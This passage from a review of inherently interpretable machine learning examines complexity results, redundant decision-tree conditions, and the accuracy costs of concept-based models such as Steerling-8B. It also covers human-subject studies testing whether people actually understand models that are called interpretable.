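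Their example shows how interactions cause the difficulty. One term depends on features 1 and 2, and another on features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are fixed. If feature 2 is 0, the terms are −2 and 3; if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the decision can't change. But adding the lowest value of each term would give −4, wrongly suggesting that it could. When many terms overlap, considering them one at a time risks such errors.

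The problem becomes easier again if the interactions stay within small, separate groups of features. Refaeli and colleagues trained models with this restriction on nine datasets and lost at most 1.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with models that included every pair. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, their method needed an average of 21% of the features to guarantee a prediction, while a simpler method that removed features one by one needed 55%. Although the guarantee covered only small changes to the input, each explanation took about 12 minutes on average, so a problem in an easier class can still take long to solve.

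Limiting the interaction order is therefore not enough to make this question easy. A designer also has to control how the interactions overlap, and that overlap is not obvious from a set of curves and heat maps.

### Unneeded conditions in decision trees

People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path that led to it. For the toy applicant, the path has three conditions: payments up to date, a score below 680, and an LTV of 80 or less. The score condition is unnecessary, because the tree would also approve the loan with a higher score. It is also misleading, since a reader might think the low score helped.

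Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found unneeded conditions almost everywhere they looked, including in textbook trees and trees learned by widely used programs. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already found an unneeded condition in a textbook tree with only three paths.

Even a small decision tree can check more features than it needs to determine a prediction. Izza and colleagues examined a tic-tac-toe tree built by a program that searches for optimal sparse trees, much as Rudin had recommended. One path checks five squares, but the prediction follows from the x's in two of them, the top-right and bottom-right corners.

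They also proved that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have a path with arbitrarily many more unneeded conditions than needed ones. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of 20 criteria. A tree has to test the criteria one after another, so an applicant who meets only the last one gets a path with 19 failures and one success, even though the success alone is enough for approval.

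A computer can remove the unneeded conditions quickly. It drops one condition from the path and checks whether the remaining conditions allow a final group with a different decision. If they don't, the condition stays out. Otherwise it is restored, and the computer moves on to the next condition. For the toy applicant, dropping the score condition doesn't make a rejection possible, but dropping either of the other two does. No more conditions can be removed from the resulting set without allowing a different decision, but a smaller sufficient set may exist, and finding the smallest is NP-complete.

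Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) conclude in *No silver bullet* that interpretable models must be explained too. This is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of inherent interpretability, which says that people need no separate explanation method. Decision trees are the standard example of a model that shouldn't need one, but removing conditions from a tree's path is a separate method applied after training.

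But the conclusion depends on what the explanation is for. The full path is an accurate record of how the tree reached its decision, and an auditor checking the software would want all of it. The shorter version is better for a borrower who wants to know what mattered. Izza and colleagues argue against trees on the condition that interpretability means having short explanations. Their argument is weaker if interpretability means being able to follow the calculation.

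### What computing time leaves out

The complexity classes in the tables do not depend on what researchers believe about readability, although a proof that P equals NP would collapse many of the differences between them. Choosing the questions is still a matter of human judgement, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings depend on that choice.

The theorems also describe how the work grows in the worst case across a whole class of models. The toy loan network with two units belongs to the hardest class in the table, yet a person can answer all four questions about it by hand. Complexity theory therefore gives no test for whether a particular lender's model counts as inherently interpretable.

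Another problem is that these results measure time relative to the size of the model. Rewriting a ReLU network as an equivalent decision tree would move several of the questions into the easier class P without making them easier to answer. The tree might have quintillions of leaves, and the computer would need time in proportion to that number.

How long a computer takes to answer a question about a model is weak evidence of how long a person would take. A computer can sort the coefficients of a linear model with 1,000 features almost instantly and report that 400 of the features are enough to guarantee a loan applicant's rejection. The answer is correct and as short as possible, but the applicant could do little with a list of 400 reasons. Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about a subjective one, and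 they don't claim to have found the right definition.

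## Training experiments: deep networks built to be interpretable, and what it costs

The complexity results apply to finished models, but an interpretable model first has to be trained, and the restrictions that make it interpretable can reduce its accuracy or lengthen its training. For tabular data, these effects are often small. For language models, the designs that come closest to ordinary accuracy still contain parts that nobody can interpret.

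### Interpretable models for tables of data

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. Nine methods predicted numbers and seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes, with four appearing in both groups. The team tuned each method separately for each dataset and capped ordinary decision trees at a depth of six, so no tree had more than 64 final groups.

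On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the best average rank went to the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves and pair terms by boosting. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next. It was followed by IGANN, an additive model whose curves come from neural networks, and by a polynomial regression with a penalty that removes terms. Trees, k-nearest neighbours and linear models did worse.

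On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults, the boosting machine had only a slight lead. Naive Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do better on a dataset from properties such as its size and class balance. This worked for numerical outcomes but hardly at all for yes-or-no ones. A lender therefore has to try several methods on its own loans, and may find that the smallest model does as well as the others.

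Smaller models can take longer to train. One method in the comparison searches for the best sparse tree instead of choosing splits one at a time. Its trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees and were only slightly less accurate, but training took about 100 times as long. Billa and colleagues call such delays an "interpretability tax". They stopped every final training run after five minutes, so a lender who retrains a model once a month would barely notice the delay.

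The comparison included no black boxes, so it can't measure how much accuracy people lose by choosing an interpretable model. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That fits the small losses that Yang and colleagues and Refaeli and colleagues measured when they restricted their own models. But there was a trade-off within one family. Polynomial regression added powers and products of features, which made it predict better than plain linear regression but also made its formulas much longer.

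### Networks made of readable operations

Single pixels and letters mean little on their own, so for photographs and text some designers instead change the operations inside a deep network.

If an ordinary unit's weights have a total length of one, its weighted sum equals the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between input and weights. A B-cos network, which Gao and colleagues include in their survey, raises the cosine to a power B:

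output = (length of input) × |cosine|ᴮ × (sign of cosine)

Suppose B is 2 and the input has length 10. If the input points in the same direction as the weights, the cosine is 1 and both kinds of unit output 10. If the cosine is 0.5, the ordinary unit outputs 5 and the B-cos unit outputs 2.5. If it is 0.1, they output 1 and 0.1 respectively. A B-cos unit therefore responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training has to turn the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

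For any one input, the cosines are fixed, so the network reduces to a single linear formula. Golden's method does something similar for ordinary language models, but training a B-cos network should make the coefficients easier to recognise as evidence. Researchers have also converted pretrained language models to B-cos networks and trained them further to make their explanations more faithful.

Like Golden's formulas, they get the effect of a change in the input wrong. When a unit's cosine is 0.5, its coefficient is also 0.5, but if the input grows slightly in the direction of the weights, the output rises at a rate of 0.875. They also leave out the intermediate steps, so a person can see which pixels counted towards "sparrow" but not how the layers combined them.

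A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has learned curves where an ordinary network has weights. With n features, its basic form is:

output = sum of Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + φ_q2(x₂) + … + φ_qn(x_n)), for q from 1 to 2n + 1

Each φ and each Φ is a curve that takes one number, so anyone can plot it. The inner sums look like additive models, but the outer curves then let features interact. For example, such a network can multiply two numbers by using this identity:

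x × y = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The four inner curves are straight lines and the two outer ones are parabolas. All six plots are easy to read, but a reader has to do some algebra to see that the network multiplies x by y. The number of curves also grows quickly with the number of features. The basic form has 15 curves for two features and 861 for 20, whereas an additive model without interactions needs only 20 for the latter.

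Researchers can sometimes prune a trained network of this kind and replace its curves with a short formula. But Hou and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Gao and colleagues, found that these networks often needed much more computation than standard ones and trained less stably. Their predictions also got worse as the networks or the number of inputs grew, which limits the design on large problems, where people most need an alternative to ordinary deep networks.

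### Experts and sparse weights

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is usually still an ordinary network, as hard to interpret as any other network of its size. Gao and colleagues add that the routing can complicate training and limit what the whole model can express.

Another approach is to remove connections. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are set to zero. Suppose each unit receives 1,000 signals in an ordinary network and ten in a sparse one. Tracing an output back through three layers then involves up to a billion paths in the ordinary network and up to 1,000 in the sparse one. The few units and connections behind a particular behaviour form a circuit, which may be small enough to study.

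Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, object that sparse weights limit how a model computes but not what its parts mean. A unit with ten inputs can be as hard to name as one with 1,000. Gao and colleagues warn that strong sparsity can also make training harder and reduce what a network can express, and Barbiero and colleagues give weight-sparse transformers only partial credit for expressive power.

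### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, the designers name the intermediate concepts before training. In the design Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network estimates these concepts from the input, and a second, usually simple model predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. The training data need labels for the concepts as well as the outcome.

Suppose a lender's network reads bank transactions and estimates two concepts between 0 and 1, "stable income" and "rising debt". The final formula is:

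risk (%) = 20 − 15 × stable income + 10 × rising debt

A borrower with 0.9 for stable income and 0.2 for rising debt gets 20 − 13.5 + 2 = 8.5%. A loan officer who knows that the borrower is about to lose their job can set stable income to zero and get 22%. But the officer can't see how the first network got from thousands of transactions to 0.9.

A bottleneck can also discard useful information. Barbiero and colleagues express this as a chain of limits on what each stage can reveal about the outcome:

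information in the prediction ≤ information in the concepts ≤ information in the input

The lender loses information if the list of concepts omits something relevant, such as the loan-to-value ratio. It also loses information if the final formula is too simple, such as a linear formula when risk depends on the square of a concept. No training method can get around these limits while the prediction depends only on the listed concepts.

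However, training can encode extra information in the concept values, an effect called leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose the first network also receives the LTV, which is not on the list of concepts. It might estimate stable income at 0.9 for people with steady wages and a low LTV, and at 0.7 for people with equally steady wages and a high LTV. Both values are close enough to "yes" that training against the concept labels penalises the difference only slightly, but the final formula adds three percentage points of risk for a high LTV. A loan officer would read the 0.7 as doubt about the borrower's wages.

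The arithmetic is still right, because raising 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the risk by three points, but the name is misleading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives a similar example in which a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender.

One remedy is to train the final model on the true concept labels instead of the first network's estimates, so that leaking has no benefit during training. The drawback is that the final model must later use estimates it wasn't trained on.

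Another remedy is a side channel, which passes unnamed information around the bottleneck. This channel can carry the missing LTV, which improves accuracy, but the model may come to rely on it and make too little use of the concepts. CB-LLM, a language model of this type, was trained adversarially to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel.

The labels may also be wrong. Labelling by hand is expensive, so designers often have another model do it. Barbiero and colleagues tested this with the concept "red" by making copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red. They had three models that handle both images and text compare the copies, and all three often ranked them incorrectly. Two of the models could change their answer when the same pair of images appeared in the opposite order.

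The researchers then repaired the worst of the three, Moondream2, without retraining it. They sorted a set of reference images by redness, matched each test image to the reference with the closest internal representation in the model, and ranked the test images by the order of their matches. Every pair came out in the right order. Moondream2 had represented redness correctly, but its answers to questions about redness were unreliable.

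### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

The largest concept-based model so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports the company's own tests of the model.

Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, Guide Labs hid some of the words in a text and trained the model to restore them. When it writes, it fills in blocks of 64 tokens and can complete the positions within a block in any order. The text first passes through 32 transformer layers, which produce a hidden state for each position. An ordinary model would send this state straight to the output layer. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

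hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Guide Labs created the 33,732 named concepts by having a language model attach about 500 million tags to 44 million passages, then grouping the tags and removing duplicates. A trained annotator used the resulting list to label the training text, and people checked a sample of the concepts in a separate study. The 101,196 unnamed concepts have no labels because the model develops them during training.

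Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a vector that raises or lowers the scores of particular words. Suppose "mortgage lending" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector gives the word "loan" 5 points. The concept contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the score for "loan". If the other named concepts add 1, the unnamed ones 3 and the residual 2, the total is 10. Removing "mortgage lending" at this last step lowers the score to exactly 6. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any prediction.

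The split is exact by construction, because the residual is whatever remains after subtracting the concepts from the hidden state. The parts would add up even if the concept vectors were random. If the concepts gave "loan" 900 points, the residual would contribute −890 to keep the total at 10. Guide Labs acknowledges that an exact split can be practically uninformative and tries to prevent this through training.

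Guide Labs trained the model to restore hidden words and to meet three other goals: the named concepts should match the labels, the unnamed ones should reconstruct what the named ones miss, and the two groups should not overlap. The labels apply to whole passages, so a concept counts as present if it appears in at least one hidden position. If two positions each give it a probability of 0.5, its probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Guide Labs also dropped the residual at random during training to discourage the model from depending on it.

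To limit leakage, Guide Labs began by feeding true concept labels to the output layer, then gradually mixed in the model's own estimates. It tested this schedule on a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. When the true labels made up at least half the mix, a language-model judge scored the match between concept names and their top words at about 3.7 out of 5. When Guide Labs phased the labels out early, the score leveled off near 2.6, although the model's ability to predict text was unaffected.

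### What stays unexplained

To measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts, Guide Labs adds up the absolute sizes of the contributions. The table shows the results at three stages of training. Mid-training was a shorter second run on better-balanced data, and instruction tuning taught the model to answer requests.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
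| Named and unnamed concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Residual | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Match between concepts and names, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The 87.6% includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it is not the share of a prediction that a person can read in words. It can also understate the residual's importance when contributions cancel. If the named concepts give a word +10, the unnamed ones −9 and the residual +1, concepts account for 95% by this measure, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. Instruction tuning nearly doubled the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which makes it harder to attribute a contribution to one group.

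Guide Labs tried removing the residual, the last unexplained channel, from the smaller test model. Concepts then accounted for 100% by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was around 31% instead of 36%. Random guessing gives 25%. Guide Labs kept the residual because the loss of ability was too large.

The computation before the split is also unexplained. A user can see that "mortgage lending" raised the score of "loan", but not how 32 transformer layers computed that the text was about mortgages. Guide Labs says that inherent interpretability, as it defines the term, covers particular questions about an output and does not make the whole model understandable.

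To find which words in the prompt mattered, Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients, an existing method that adds up the output's sensitivity as each word changes from a blank to its actual value. Guide Labs trained its model with some words hidden, so blanks are normal inputs, which should make the results more reliable than in an ordinary model. But the explanation still comes from a method separate from the model.

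Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling from outside Guide Labs, although the company thanks Barbiero for comments on its paper. They measured how much of the change in the model's prediction when the input changed could be explained by changes in the most active named concepts, on a scale from 0 (all of it) to 1 (none). With about 500 concepts, the score fell below 0.1. By comparison, the reasoning that another model, Qwen2.5, wrote out alongside its answers scored above 0.8.

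The result suggests that Steerling's named concepts are closely tied to its predictions. But Steerling computes its concept activations from the same hidden state as its predictions, so a large enough set of concepts would probably pass this test whatever their names meant. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect. When they allowed only 16, the predictions got worse.

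### What Steerling's concepts cost

To measure the cost of the concept module, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of computing power. It did this for diffusion models and for ordinary autoregressive ones, which write one token after another. The fitted trends give these reductions in prediction error for each tenfold increase in compute:

| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
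|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

Guide Labs attributes much of the difference to the list of concepts, which has the same length in every model. The concept module therefore makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling, which puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. This explanation is less flattering to the concept models than the face-value reading of the results, which is that they would eventually catch up.

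The runs do support the more modest conclusion that the performance penalty for interpretability did not grow with scale over the range Guide Labs tested. A curve fitted to the small models also predicted Steerling's error fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72). Predictions for much larger models are less certain. The same curve gives 1.94 as the lowest error such a model could ever reach, but the 90% interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

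The interpretability measures also improved with compute in the small models. The larger of these recognised labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. Steerling's own training did not always follow this trend. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third of the first run, which Guide Labs attributes partly to hiding too many words at that stage and partly to using true concept labels less.

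Guide Labs then compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used two to 16 times as much compute. The scores below are percentages averaged over seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
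| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | — |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs says the base model is within about 10% of its peers on average, but the gap in the table is 11%. For the instruction-tuned version, which most people would use, the gap is 26%. The peers date from 2023 to 2025, so "competitive" means competitive with small models that newer ones have since overtaken. Most of the peers' scores come from other teams' reports, and those teams may have set up the tests differently.

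We can't tell how much of either gap comes from making Steerling interpretable, because the model also had disadvantages unrelated to its concepts. It had less compute, and its original training data contained little mathematics or computer code. Guide Labs also hid too many words late in the first run, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training raised that score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. A fair test would need a second eight-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module, and the benchmark comparison doesn't include one.

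Named concepts are also supposed to let users control the model. To steer Steerling towards a topic, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers before the split. A language-model judge rates from 0 to 2 how strongly the text expresses the concept and how well it reads, and a combined score penalises weakness in either.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
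| Asking for the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active during steering, however strong the signal. Guide Labs added steering exercises to mid-training, and steering improved, but its combined score was still no better than that of a plain prompt request. Changing a concept's contribution at the last step has an exactly known effect on the word scores, but steering starts earlier, so its effect also depends on layers that nobody can interpret.

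### Whether the trade-off is an artefact of design

Barbiero and colleagues make a stronger claim than Guide Labs. They derive model designs from formal conditions for interpretability and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their own design combines a concept bottleneck with a residual model that cannot interfere with it.

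In the lender's case, the bottleneck would first learn to predict risk using only stable income and rising debt. The residual model would then learn to correct the remaining errors using the raw transactions. If both parts were trained together, as is usual, the residual model might quickly find a shortcut, leaving the bottleneck little to learn.

Suppose the residual adds 3 points to the bottleneck's estimate of 8.5% for the borrower, bringing the total to 11.5%. The design also aims for a change in a concept to move the estimate and the total equally. If the loan officer sets stable income to zero, the bottleneck's estimate rises 13.5 points to 22%, and the total should rise by the same amount to 25%.

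Barbiero and colleagues tested the idea on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured how much changing a concept affected the next token, as well as perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better).

| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Lowest | — |
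| Bottleneck only | More than ten times the ordinary model's | Strongest |
| Bottleneck with an unrestricted residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the bottleneck's |
| Steerling-like model | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Weakest |
| New design | Lowest of the interpretable models | About twice that with an unrestricted residual |
| New design, residual off | Similar to the bottleneck alone | Same as with the residual on |

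The weak effect in the Steerling-like model is not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers changed its concepts in early layers but changed the other models' concepts in the bottleneck. The remaining rows suggest that keeping the two parts separate works as intended. The new design was more accurate than one with an unrestricted residual, and its concepts had more influence.

According to the paper's abstract, the new models "match" opaque ones without any compromise on interpretability, but its results section reports that they close most of the perplexity gap, not all of it. With the residual turned off, the new design is about as inaccurate as the plain bottleneck, so its good performance depends on the residual, which has no named concepts.

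By this standard, a lender could remove the trade-off from any model by fitting a two-feature logistic regression, training a large neural network to correct its errors, and adding the two outputs. The regression would be as readable as before and the total as accurate as the network could make it, but nobody could explain the correction. Barbiero and colleagues have shown that a system can combine a readable model with an accurate one without making the readable one harder to read. They haven't shown that people can read the accurate prediction, and their chain of limits implies that concepts alone can't match the accuracy of the full input when they leave out something relevant.

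Still, because the two parts are separate, a loan officer can switch off the residual for one borrower and compare the two estimates, which an ordinary network doesn't allow. If the risk is 8.5% without the residual and 11.5% with it, and the lender's limit is 10%, the officer knows that the borrower would have qualified on the named concepts alone and that the residual added the 3 percentage points behind the rejection for no stated reason.

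## Experiments with people: whether models called interpretable are understood

Studies with people test understanding directly, which counting a network's linear regions or proving complexity theorems does not. Participants are usually asked to work out a model's output, predict how it will respond to a change, or notice when it is wrong. A presentation that helps people with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

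### Working out the answer by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested the first two abilities on 1,000 people online. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny ReLU network, all trained on made-up data with two to five features. Participants first worked out whether the model would output yes or no for a given input. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output. This time, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

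Someone guessing would answer each question correctly 50% of the time and both correctly about 25% of the time. The results cover the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort.

| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

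The order fits the usual lists, but the gaps are smaller than the lists suggest. On the first question, participants did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with the network. More than a third of them answered incorrectly when using a logistic regression with at most five features. Participants clearly failed with the network only after the change, when they did not do significantly better than guessing.

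Format may explain part of the tree's lead. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets of multiplications and additions. The logistic regression worksheet ended with an exponential formula that participants could paste into a search engine, though they didn't need it because the answer was yes whenever the total on the line above was zero or more. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of model from the effect of its format.

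Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. In one tree, an answer at a depth of five took 17 operations, and one at a depth of ten took 32. People took longer when there were more operations, whatever the kind of model, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the networks required that many, so the difficulty could come from the kind of model instead. In six earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, more complex if-then rules also slowed people down but did not clearly make them less accurate.

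### One linear model, shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided the problem of comparing different kinds of model by using only linear ones. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a model. Some of them saw this formula:

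price ($) = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Others saw a version with eight features. For each version, half of the participants saw the prediction but not the coefficients. All the versions gave the same rounded predictions on ten ordinary apartments. A definition based only on structure would give a model the same label whether its coefficients were visible or hidden.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. The paper's test statistic implies an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations in participants' average errors. The number of features mattered more than whether the coefficients were visible. People who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors than any other group, including those who saw no coefficients.

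Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. Participants followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have made better estimates by accepting its predictions. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction after making their own estimate. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved half the distance. This measure showed no significant difference either.

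To test whether people notice mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, of which the bathrooms contribute $1,050,000. The problem is visible in the formula, yet participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. The effect was small, about $37,000 going by the paper's variance table. It appeared again in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth.

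The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the disadvantage. The coefficients might distract people from the odd number of bathrooms, or people who had just predicted the model's price might stick too closely to that figure. In the fourth experiment, nobody had to predict the model's price, and those who saw coefficients still did worse. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference was no longer significant. This makes distraction the better explanation. The results also suggest that a lender could improve decisions without changing the model, by flagging unusual applications or asking loan officers for their own estimate first.

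### Tables, trees and points

The same predictions can also be easier or harder to use depending on their layout. The toy loan tree can appear as two questions, three rules or a table with four cells. Huysmans and colleagues tested these three formats on inexperienced users in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). The users answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Lists of interpretable models name trees and rules but rarely tables.

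Size alone is also a poor guide for designers. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that equating comprehensibility with simplicity could produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) examined a situation close to the lender's problem. It asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan. One group of 100 got no explanation. Another got a points table from a logistic regression with whole-number coefficients. The other two groups got post-hoc explanations of a neural network. One got Shapley values, and the other got counterfactuals, which gave the loan amount and duration that would have turned the refusal into an approval. Participants then answered two questions on each of three subjects, so the average scores below are out of 2.

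| Explanation | Which features helped or hurt | How to improve the application | What would happen with other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The points table did best on two of the three topics. Shapley values did best on the other, which makes sense because they show which features counted for or against the applicant. They also gave people false confidence. Participants who saw them felt better able to improve their application than those with no explanation (4.46 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale), but scored barely higher when tested.

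Some of the right answers went against common sense, such as that asking for a larger loan improved the chance of approval. This probably explains why the group without an explanation did so badly on questions about how to improve an application. The points table listed what each answer was worth, while the Shapley values covered only the applicant's current details. The result is good evidence that ordinary borrowers can use a points table with six features, and that it helps them with more of their questions than a post-hoc explanation does. It doesn't show that they could use a logistic regression with 60 features.

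### Data scientists and planted errors

People who build models for a living might be expected to do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six of them had an additive model with plots of its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP plots. The researchers had planted errors in the data to see who would find them:

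| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, as if someone had filled in missing values | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of government job | 1 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands for hours worked | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, possibly out of date | 10 of 11 |

The false ages made predictions spike at 38, the sort of oddity that a plotted curve should reveal. Nearly everyone recognised the problem with old data, but they could do that without reading a plot. The counts combine both tools, so they don't show how many users of the additive model missed each error.

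Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a tutorial. Participants tended to favour deploying a model despite noticing suspicious features. They still did so when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, though this was less common among more experienced participants.

Räz distinguishes understanding a formula from knowing whether it is right about the world. A data scientist who sees that the prediction jumps at 38 has understood the curve. To conclude that somebody filled in missing ages, they also need to know how datasets go wrong. An additive model makes the curve easier to understand but can't supply that knowledge.

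### Prototype networks and photographs of birds

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They compared GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the important parts of an image, with three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and shows it as a heat map. ProtoPNet is a prototype network, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

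In one task, participants saw a predicted bird species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers hid the species' names to stop people from relying on what they already knew. The last column covers only images the network had classified correctly.

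| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right species out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. People did best in the four-way choice with GradCAM, the post-hoc method, but when the network was wrong, their score with it fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing. In the first task, BagNet and ProtoPNet were somewhat better than GradCAM at helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The label "interpretable by design" therefore didn't predict which method would help more.

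BagNet always predicts the species with the strongest heat map, yet participants shown four maps identified its prediction only 50.4% of the time when that prediction was right and 30% when it was wrong. The maps looked too alike for people to apply this simple rule.

People can follow ProtoTree's decisions only if they see the resemblances between image parts that decide which branch to take. Its tree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants got 86.5% on a practice exercise with an ordinary small tree, so they understood how trees work. But their ratings of how similar two image parts looked barely correlated with the network's scores (0.06).

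*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these studies asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, and that they grouped the prototypes by species and hid the network's activation values, which is not how many prototype networks operate. The objection is reasonable, and a fairer layout might have produced better scores. But the researchers who ran the studies simplified the explanations because the full versions were too much for people to take in, and that also counts against the claim that the networks are easy to understand.

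Prototypes have worked better on other data. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which collected more than 2,100 responses, prototypes helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed, for both text and tables. LIME, a post-hoc method, also improved people's predictions for tables.

### The names of Steerling's concepts

For the language model Steerling-8B, Guide Labs tested whether people recognise the concepts in its library. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes, the researchers listed the words most typical of each concept, using a ratio called lift:

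lift = share of the concept's passages with the word / share of all passages with the word

If "escrow" appears in 2% of passages about mortgage lending but only 0.01% of all passages, its lift is 200, which would put it high on the list.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list themselves and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept, with an average rating of 3.52. Annotators recognised a concept in 55% of their responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. This means that less than half of the variation in ratings came from differences between concepts, and the rest came from annotators rating the same concept differently.

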